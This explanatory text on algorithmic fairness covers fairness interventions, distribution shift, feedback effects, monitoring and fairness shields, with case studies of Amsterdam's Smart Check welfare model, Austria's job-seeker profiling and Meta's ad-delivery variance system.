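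Changing the type of model may help more than adding another fairness method. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 400 method variants on ten datasets. They tested the methods separately, not in combination, and measured only predictive parity, based on how far scores were from actual outcomes in the worst-served group. Methods that used no group labels did not consistently beat ordinary tuning for accuracy. An unmodified XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, was often fairer and more accurate than neural networks with fairness methods added.

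### Finding the cause or correcting the decision

Black and colleagues argue that teams should look for the cause of a disparity instead of choosing fairness methods by habit. Under their approach, a team lists the choices that could have produced the disparity, changes the most plausible one, retrains the model and measures again. For example, a team that traced a gap to deleting applicants without an income record could restore those rows, which would avoid the legal risk of treating applicants differently by group.

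The search for a better model can be slow without good diagnostic tools, as the case of the lender Upstart shows. Under a 2020 agreement with the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, the law firm Relman Colfax found a disparity between Black and white applicants. The firm then tried many subsets of the input variables and found a less discriminatory model, with some loss of performance. By the time it finished, Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think that looking for causes across the whole pipeline might have led to a better alternative sooner.

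Finding causes is difficult even for people with training. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm. Teams then had 30 minutes to explain a harm in a field they chose and propose a remedy. One team blamed disparities against Black families in child-welfare scores on the system's use of only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how that would cause them. Other teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. The students had no model or data to experiment with, so the exercise tested only their ability to form hypotheses.

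Correcting the final decision doesn't require diagnosing the earlier steps, because it acts on the result that applicants receive after those steps have had their effects. Hsu and colleagues add that it takes less engineering work, because a central team can attach the same kind of adjustment to many models without understanding how each works, and can easily test a model with and without it. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that an adjustment after training matched the results of training-stage methods almost exactly.

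Correcting a system's outputs after the fact may not leave the people affected better off. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six such corrections on 42,138 student records, under the conditions a college faces when a vendor controls its system for spotting students at risk. None gave consistent gains. Improvements for one group opened new gaps for another, and well-represented students benefited most. A late correction also cannot help people whom an earlier stage turned away, or make up for a badly chosen target. The final decision is the best place to measure a disparity, but a team that can identify the cause should normally fix the disparity where it arises, especially if the alternative is a separate cut-off for each group.

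### What developers use

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers use 13 open-source fairness libraries. Among 1,885 candidate projects on GitHub, the researchers found 204 that actually used one. Some were learning exercises, while others addressed problems in law, business and health care. Developers mostly measured gaps between groups rather than the treatment of individuals or subgroups. To reduce bias, they most often used training-stage methods, particularly fairness constraints.

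This preference is surprising because adjusting a finished model's decisions is much easier. It may partly reflect which tools are available, since *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) found that about half of the actively maintained tools support training-stage methods, slightly more than support data-stage ones. Public projects may also differ from the private code of banks and employers.

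Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts from the libraries' own discussion pages. Many concerned bugs and installation, but users also asked what fairness meant in their setting, which method to choose, and how to check whether it had worked.

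## Change after deployment: shifting data, feedback and monitoring

A test before release shows how a model treats past applicants. The gap between groups varies by chance from one sample to the next, but it can also shift because the applicants or the economy have changed. Tests on old data cannot rule out such a shift.

### Which measures survive which change

*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift. The inputs can change, the outcome can become more or less common, or the same inputs can come to indicate a different outcome. For a lender, this means a change in who applies, in the share of applicants who repay, or in the link between an applicant's record and repayment.

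The mildest change in who applies is a rise in group B's share of applicants, with the mix of people within each group unchanged. Every rate within a group then stays the same, and so does every comparison between groups. A change in the mix of people who apply from a group is more disruptive. Suppose a lender's model approves only high earners, 76% of whom repay, compared with 28% of low earners. An advertising campaign then raises the number of high earners among B's 400 applicants from 100 to 200. B's selection rate doubles from 25% to 50%, and its true-positive rate rises from 47.5% to 73.1%, although the model hasn't changed. The share of approved borrowers who repay stays at 76%, but only because everyone approved has the same chance of repaying.

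Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when only base rates change. They assume that, within each group, borrowers who repay have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do borrowers who default. True-positive and false-positive rates then stay the same, so equal opportunity and equalized odds are preserved exactly, but selection rates and predictive values change.

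Take the lender that adjusted its cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity. Its true-positive rate is 83.3% in both groups, and its false-positive rate in B is 23.9%. If B's repayment rate falls from 40% to 25%, B's selection rate becomes

0.25 × 83.3% + 0.75 × 23.9% = 38.8%

The other group's rate was 47.7% before. Group A's rate is still 55%, so the impact ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.70. Without changing anything, the lender now fails the four-fifths rule, though it still satisfies equal opportunity.

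Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the groups' base rates move in an exact proportion. In the example, A's repayment rate would have to fall by 12.6 points at the same time to keep the gap in selection rates constant.

The same fall in repayment can have the opposite result if the cause is different. Suppose a factory closes and 60 of the 160 good borrowers in B can no longer repay, but their credit records have not changed.

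| Group B | Before | Base rate falls, error rates unchanged | Factory closes, records unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 160 of 400 | 100 of 400 | 100 of 400 |
| True-positive rate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| False-positive rate | 23.9% | 23.9% | 35.8% |
| Selection rate | 47.7% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Impact ratio | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Share of approved who repay | 69.9% | 53.8% | 43.7% |

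After the closure, the impact ratio stays the same but the false-positive rate rises by half. The true-positive rate is also unchanged, but only because the example assumes that the closure affected approved and rejected borrowers equally often.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general conditions under which a fairness gap carries over to a new setting. A gap in selection rates carries over if the model's inputs have the same distribution within each group as before. A gap in equalized odds carries over if the inputs have the same distribution within each combination of group and outcome.

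### What happened in real data

Real changes rarely meet these conditions. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from 17 US sites and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 on the Colombian cases.

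To find out what had changed, the team drew a diagram of which variables influence which. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets so that its causes matched, then tested whether the variable itself still differed. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition. The datasets met none of the requirements for fairness to carry over from one to the other.

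In their other test, the team used data from intensive-care units in a single hospital. They trained a model to predict stays of more than three days on 17,641 patients in general units, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 badly in the general units and well in the cardiac units. (The bias in Amsterdam's welfare model also reversed direction in use.) The team then used the general-unit patients to correct the model for equalized odds by age. The correction reduced the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16.

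Place also mattered more than time in US census data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested them on the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in selection rates could move in either direction, and a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. With or without a fairness method, a national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap barely changed. The economy grew steadily in those years, so the result is weak evidence about what a recession would do.

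Adjusting cut-offs locally may be worth the effort for a company that operates in several places. When Ding and colleagues adjusted them state by state instead of nationally, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.2% and the national gap stayed below one point.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a longer medical study, found more drift. It covered 1.74 million operations at hospitals for US veterans. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between Black and white patients widened for pneumonia, because accuracy fell further for Black patients, but stayed stable for readmission.

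The team also tested a system that adjusted a model's predicted probabilities, without retraining the model, whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated. The system did this twice for deaths, six times for readmissions and four times for pneumonia. The accuracy gap between the sexes returned nearly to its original size for readmissions and widened more slowly for deaths, but did not clearly change for pneumonia.

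One update to the pneumonia model reopened a gap in calibration between men and women. Calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap, and recalibration then helped men more. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so monitoring overall calibration mostly measures calibration for men. Tracking gaps alone can also mislead, since a gap can close because predictions got worse for the better-served group.

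*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the racial gap in selection rates ranged from about 1 to 3 points across test years, while the gap in true-positive rates ranged from 1 to 8 points. The largest changes coincided with a partly simulated recession, so the figures are only suggestive.

### Preparing a model for change

A lender that expects a particular change, such as more applicants from group B, can prepare for it by giving B's records more weight in training. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses such weights to simulate deployment with a different mix of groups. The weights are correct only if the makeup of each group stays the same.

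If the future mix is unknown, the lender can choose a range of possible mixes and require the constraint to hold throughout. It might assume that between 15% and 50% of B's applicants will have high incomes, and that the model will keep approving the same share of each income band. B's selection rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two bands, so the largest gap occurs at one end of the range, and the lender needs to check only the two ends. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real share falls outside the range, for example at 10%.

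Shifty, an algorithm that Stephen Giguere and colleagues published in 2022, adds a statistical safety test for changes of this kind and returns no model if none passes. In the experiments for *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Shifty returned no model in up to five of ten runs at a given setting.

Another approach keeps only the input variables that meet the conditions for fairness to carry over. Schrouff and colleagues point out that this approach cannot handle a direct change in the outcome, such as new rules for diagnosing a disease. In their intensive-care data, it would have left no usable variables. Fine-tuning a model for each new site avoids that problem, but it requires some labelled cases from every site and leaves the organisation with many models to maintain.

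Asiaee and Aryan's method needs no new outcomes. It estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled applications, corrects the scores, and sets new cut-offs for each group to restore demographic parity. The simplest way to estimate the base rate is to run the selection-rate formula backwards:

(38.8% − 23.9%) / (83.3% − 23.9%) ≈ 25%

This gives the right answer when only the base rate has changed. After the factory closure, the selection rate would still be 47.7%, and the formula would give a repayment rate of 40% when the true figure was 25%.

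### When a constraint harms the group it should help

So far, the population has changed for outside reasons, but lending decisions change it too. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse score. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of one round of this feedback. In their simulation, repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

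75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment, ρ, is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs ρ to be above 80%, so it turns away some people whom a loan would help on average. A constraint that makes the bank lend a little more can benefit them. If it makes the bank lend much more, the new borrowers' losses outweigh the gains and the group's average score falls.

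Applying the same point values to group B in the lending example gives these results:

| Rule for group B | Approved | Repay | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 140 | 112 | +10.5 |
| Equal-opportunity mix of cut-offs | 191 | 133 | +3.5 |
| Lower cut-off for everyone | 216 | 144 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity mix, after B's repayment rate falls to 25% | 155 | 83 | −11.3 |

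Matching A's selection rate of 55% would take 220 approvals and make the change negative. The last row is more troubling because the lender still satisfies equal opportunity, but its loans now worsen the average credit record of the group the rule was meant to help.

Liu and colleagues prove when such harm occurs. If a bank has more to lose from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, than the borrower does, then maximising profit never lowers a group's average score. Demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for both groups, can lower the disadvantaged group's average score if that group is small and lending to it at the other group's rate would reduce its scores. Size matters because the most profitable common rate is then close to the most profitable rate for the larger group.

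Equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would, if the score already identifies a larger share of good borrowers in that group than in the other.

The team tested the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When it lost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered their average score, because the bank was already so cautious. A bank that underestimates a group's ability to repay also starts out too strict, which makes a constraint more likely to help.

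These conclusions depend on the 75 and 150 points, which the researchers chose rather than measured. They also assumed that a rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. A lender with records of how people fared after earlier decisions could do better by constraining the delayed effect itself, as *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's gain subject to a limit on lost profit.

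Feedback can also work in a constraint's favour. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules that each offer the best available trade-off on past data, then evaluates each rule on the population that results from it. Under Liu's values, a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying, the bank's break-even point, raises that person's score by 30 points on average, so they may be a safer applicant next time.

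A fairer rule that aims to improve the position of the worst-off group can also reduce the lender's losses, if accepting disadvantaged applicants at that point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them. A rule that aims for equality may also cut approvals in the advantaged group, in which case the lender's total losses fall only if it gains more on one group than it loses on the other. When the analysis of the 2003 credit scores assigned no cost to rejections, for any rule that gave fairness very little weight, some fairer rule was better for one side and no worse for the other.

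The two papers are compatible, because a little extra lending near the break-even point can help everyone, while a large increase can hurt the people who receive the loans. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions may seem to improve as its borrowers become worse off, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to predict.

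### Missing outcomes, adaptation and the longer run

Lenders learn only what happens to the people they approve, a problem known as selective labels. They can therefore calculate selection rates and predictive values, but not true-positive rates. Because equal opportunity compares true-positive rates across groups, lenders cannot check it, even though it is the measure most robust to changes in base rates.

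Retraining a model on the records of approved borrowers can entrench its mistakes. With the original cut-off in the lending example, those records show a repayment rate of 80% in B, not 40%, and include nobody from below the cut-off. If the model wrongly rejects people who are paid in cash, the records will never show that they would have repaid. Predictive policing has a related problem because police record more crime in the neighbourhoods they watch most closely.

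The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise reject. In B, that means 26 people, of whom about five would repay and about 21 would default. The lender could then estimate B's true-positive rate, but only as somewhere between roughly 62% and 80%. Valdrighi and colleagues note that these experiments raise ethical concerns in some settings, such as deciding bail by a coin flip.

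Applicants may also adapt to the rule. If a score rewards a long credit history, an applicant can ask a relative to add her to an old credit-card account, which lengthens her record without making her a safer borrower. Suppose 40 people in A who would default pass the cut-off this way, while nobody in B has a relative with such an account. A's false-positive rate rises from 12.5% to 29.2%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.77. The lender could raise its cut-off, but Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2018 that this makes qualified people work harder to prove themselves, and that the burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

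A group can shrink over several rounds. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model in which the number of customers in a group depends on how many stay and how many arrive. Suppose a lender has 600 customers in group A and 400 in group B, and each group gains 60 new customers a year. If 90% of A's customers stay each year, A remains at 600. If the service suits B's customers less well and only 70% of them stay, B declines towards 200. B's share of the data then falls from 40% towards 25%, which may make the next model worse for B and drive more people away.

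A fairness constraint can hold in every round of decisions and still fail overall. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found this for equal opportunity in a lending simulation in 2020. Suppose a bank approves 80% of good borrowers from each of two groups, A and B, in a boom year and 50% in a lean year. If 300 good borrowers from A apply in the boom year and 100 in the lean year, while 100 from B apply in the boom year and 300 in the lean year, the two-year approval rates for good borrowers are 72.5% for A and 57.5% for B.

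### Detecting a change

A lender can track selection rates daily, but the credit scores that Liu and colleagues used defined default over 18 to 24 months, so a fall in true-positive rates could go unnoticed for that long. Many lenders also have to infer who belongs to which group. If neighbourhoods change, those inferences can become less accurate and create the appearance of drift.

Small numbers are a further obstacle. If B's 400 applicants arrived evenly over ten months, about 16 good borrowers would apply each month. Even if the lender knew who they were, a true-positive rate of 70% measured on n of them would have a standard error of

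√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For 16 people that is 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the original 13-point gap between the groups. For 160 people it is under 4 points. Pooling ten months of data gives that precision but delays detection of a change. If the true rate dropped to 50%, the ten-month average would still be about 66% two months later. Even with 1.74 million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few patients who were neither Black nor white to track them by quarter.

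Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A lender that runs a separate test each month, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. Sequential tests keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the lender checks.

One such test works like a series of bets against the claim that B's true-positive rate is at least 70%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 each time the model rejects a good borrower and by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 each time the model approves one. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has dropped to 50%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 34 good borrowers, or roughly two months. A drop to 60% could take years to detect, because the multipliers are chosen for a drop to 50%. A hospital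 that learns every patient's outcome can use this test directly, but a lender would have to apply it to something it can observe, such as repayment among approved borrowers.

Run-time monitors give a running estimate of a system's bias instead of an alarm. In 2023, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues described monitors that update this estimate after every decision and attach a margin of error with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee covers the estimate's accuracy but does not limit the bias itself, and it holds if the decisions come from the kind of random process the monitor assumes.

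### Shields that change decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets software overrule the model. The software, called a shield, receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. It must keep the gap between groups within a set limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, with the lowest expected total penalty.

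The software works backwards from the last decision. A final tally within the tolerance has a penalty of zero, and any other tally has an infinite penalty. For every earlier tally, it compares the expected penalty of keeping the recommendation with that of reversing it, which includes a penalty for the reversal itself, and chooses the option with the lower total. For demographic parity it tracks only four running counts, the applicants and approvals in each group, so the calculation for 100 decisions took about a second.

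Suppose the approval rates for groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points over 100 applicants. After 99 decisions, the lender has approved 33 of 60 people in A and 17 of 39 in B. The last applicant is from B, and the model recommends rejection. Rejection would leave approval rates of 55% in A and 42.5% in B, so the shield approves the loan, which brings B to 45%. An identical applicant the next day might be rejected, because a new count would have started.

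In tests on four datasets, models without a shield broke the tolerance in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while shielded models never broke it. The guarantee does not depend on predicting who will apply, because the shield counts actual decisions. This is an advantage over methods that rely on assumptions about how the data will change. A wrong forecast only makes the shield intervene more often than necessary.

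The guarantee is harder to extend over time, because the gap in selection rates can stay within the tolerance in each period but exceed it over all periods combined. Cano and colleagues therefore tested shields over ten periods of 50 decisions. Reusing the same shield each period kept the cumulative gap within the tolerance in 95.7% of runs. Recalculating the shield each period from the full history kept the gap within the tolerance in every run, although the proof that this works requires enough applicants from both groups.

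With a tolerance of 10 points over a single period, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by at most 9 points. Enforcing equal opportunity lowered it by between 2 and 20 points on most datasets and by more than 50 on German credit data. Equal opportunity also requires the true outcome of every case after the decision, and a lender does not have the outcomes of rejected cases. Because a shield changes decisions according to the applicant's group, a US lender would face the same objection as with group-specific cut-offs.

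## What happened in deployed systems and in audits

Amsterdam reweighted the training data for a welfare model and confirmed that the gap between nationalities had almost disappeared. When the model screened new applications, a gap appeared in the opposite direction. Few organisations let outsiders examine a failure like this, but Amsterdam gave journalists its code, documents and results for each group.

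### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs a closer look from investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them.

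Amsterdam trained its Smart Check model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to the risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

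The city chose the false-positive share as its fairness measure because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the group's size. Officials rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (1 − PPV), because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false-positive share is also practical because the city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags.

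Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

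The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On the city's measure, which covers all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7% on its own measure, the model would still have flagged 34.0% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 25.9% of such Dutch applicants.

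The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

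The city reweighed the training data to correct the model. Among people whose cases had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite among people whose cases had not needed investigation. The false-positive shares of the two nationality groups became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other gap, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

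In the summer of 2023 Smart Check began screening live applications.

| Who did the screening | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on test applications | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighed model, on test applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighed model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

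The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying applications with problems. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the experiment. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, with the biases the city had measured in them.

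### Why the bias reversed

More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. This difference probably explains why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved that problem.

A fall in base rates alone is a poor explanation for the reversal. Suppose the reweighed model had false-positive rates of 25.9% for Dutch and 34.0% for non-Dutch applicants, which would give equal false-positive shares in the table's data. If these rates stayed the same and only 7% of new applicants in each group needed investigation, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. That would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, but the disparity in the pilot went the other way. Something else must have changed, such as the mix of people applying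 within each group, the link between the 15 features and real problems, or the way staff judged the cases.

The last of these explanations is plausible, because the city admitted that its label was open to interpretation. Experts had judged the flagged cases in the test. Enforcement staff judged those in the pilot, according to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of public algorithms. If the two groups applied different standards, the number of "wrong" flags could shift even if the model flagged the same kinds of people. The pilot's gaps ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

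Chance may also have contributed to the gap, since the model scored only about 1,600 applications in the pilot. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be 1.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 2.1 standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance.

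The evidence has other weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighed model differed slightly from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

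Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam dates it from April to July. Lighthouse Reports also writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare the model with, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If caseworkers did screen the same applications, their decisions could help show whether the applicants had changed.

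### Whether improving one measure must worsen another

Lighthouse Reports argues from the case that whenever base rates differ, reducing the gap in false-positive rates is "mathematically guaranteed" to widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share of people flagged, or in both.

The impossibility theorems do not go that far. They prove that the gaps cannot all be zero, but a model that starts with large gaps on every measure may be able to reduce several of them together. The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose Amsterdam had cancelled a random 22.5% of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants:

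- The gap in false-positive shares would have closed completely, at 13.7% for both groups.
- The gap in false-positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 8.
- The gap in the share of people flagged would have fallen from 18.5 points to 6.5.
- The false discovery rates would have stayed at 39.6% and 33.3%, because a random cut removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion.

No gap on these measures would have grown. The lottery would have been a bad policy, because it would have missed more applications with real problems and treated people differently by nationality, but as a counterexample it disproves the claim. The theorems become a constraint only once the gaps are small.

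Amsterdam's method did involve the trade-off, however. The reweighing substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap for parents, though no theorem made this unavoidable, and the city could have found the problem before the pilot if it had checked. A spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### Austria's job-seeker profiling

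Austria's public employment service built a model to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate support on the middle group. It assumed that people with high chances would need little help, and planned a different, cheaper kind of support for those with low chances. The country's data-protection authority halted the project in August 2020, before it went into use nationwide.

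Critics had focused on the model's published formula, which deducted points for being a woman. In one version the deduction was 0.14 in log-odds, so a woman would score 46.5% where an otherwise identical man scored 50%. A further deduction for caring duties applied only to women.

Eva Achterhold and colleagues re-analysed the model in 2025, using records of young job seekers in Vienna. The model misclassified more than 30% of them, which they considered too many for practical use. It was indeed biased by sex, but it tended to place women wrongly in the group with high chances, where they would have lost priority for support. Removing the deduction from the formula would have raised women's scores and put more of them in that group. Because a high score could do harm, nobody could tell from the sign of a coefficient whom the model disadvantaged.

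Most of the fairness methods the team tried reduced the bias without making predictions worse. But the team tested them on past records, and Amsterdam's reweighing had also worked on past records. The Viennese results also cover only young people, although age was one of the strongest factors in the Austrian formula.

### How Meta steers its adverts

Meta adopted a fairness constraint to settle a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on protected attributes to determine who saw housing adverts. Under the settlement described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available at the time. It also stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta later chose to extend the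 system to job and credit adverts.

The system deals with a disparity that can arise even if the advertiser targets everyone equally, because Meta's software prefers to show an advert to people who seem likely to click on it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Meta first defines an eligible audience, made up of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advert on its platforms in the past 30 days. It then compares each group's share of the impressions, meaning the times that users saw this advert, with the same group's share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received:

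variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women should each receive 50% of the impressions but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

To reduce the variance, Meta adjusts what the advertiser bids. Whenever a user is about to see an advert, the candidates compete in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

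total value = bid × estimated chance of a click or other action + quality score

Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 10, an estimated chance of 2% and a quality score of 0.05, for a total of 0.25 (10 × 0.02 + 0.05). It loses to a rival with a total of 0.28. If too few women have seen the advert and the user is probably a woman, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2. The total rises to 0.29 and the advert wins.

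A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid, using a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, to which Meta adds noise for privacy. The model does not receive the user's race or sex, but the summary must contain information about group membership, or the adjustments could not change the mix of people who see the advert. In effect, the system uses the summary as a proxy for group membership to reduce a disparity.

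### The thresholds and the reviewer's results

The settlement requires only a minimum share of housing adverts to have a variance of 10% or less, and sets another minimum share for 5% or less. The table compares those targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse, a consultancy, is the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent.

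| Maximum variance | 300 or more impressions: required / achieved | Over 1,000 impressions: required / achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% / 93.7% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% / 86.3% | 84.5% / 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% / 83.8% | 81.0% / 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% / 64.0% | 61.0% / 68.8% |

Meta met every target by a wider margin than before. In late 2023 it had only just met the two race targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions, at 81.3% and 58.8%, according to an earlier report by Guidehouse.

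The reviewer, Guidehouse, recalculated Meta's figures and got exactly the same results. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic and not the underlying counts. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data it had built, and found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Meta uses a cut-off of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

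The variance limits allow larger disparities than they appear to. With two groups of equal size, a 10% variance allows a 40 to 60 split, which has an impact ratio of 0.67 and would fail the four-fifths rule, while the 5% limit allows a 45 to 55 split, which would pass with a ratio of 0.82. Small groups have even less protection, because if a racial group should receive 8% of an advert's impressions and receives none, the variance is only 8%.

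The settlement's measure also counts impressions rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. Large adverts count no more than small ones, so Meta could in principle meet the target using small adverts alone. Using data on 32,867 political adverts, and assuming that housing adverts vary in size similarly, Imana and colleagues estimated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all impressions. They do not present evidence that Meta has done this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and sex, and not combinations of the two or attributes such as disability.

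### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying 36 pairs of adverts, with a budget of $20 per advert, for products such as golf, hair care, insurance and university courses. In each pair they labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switched the system on. Half the pairs measured delivery by race and half by sex.

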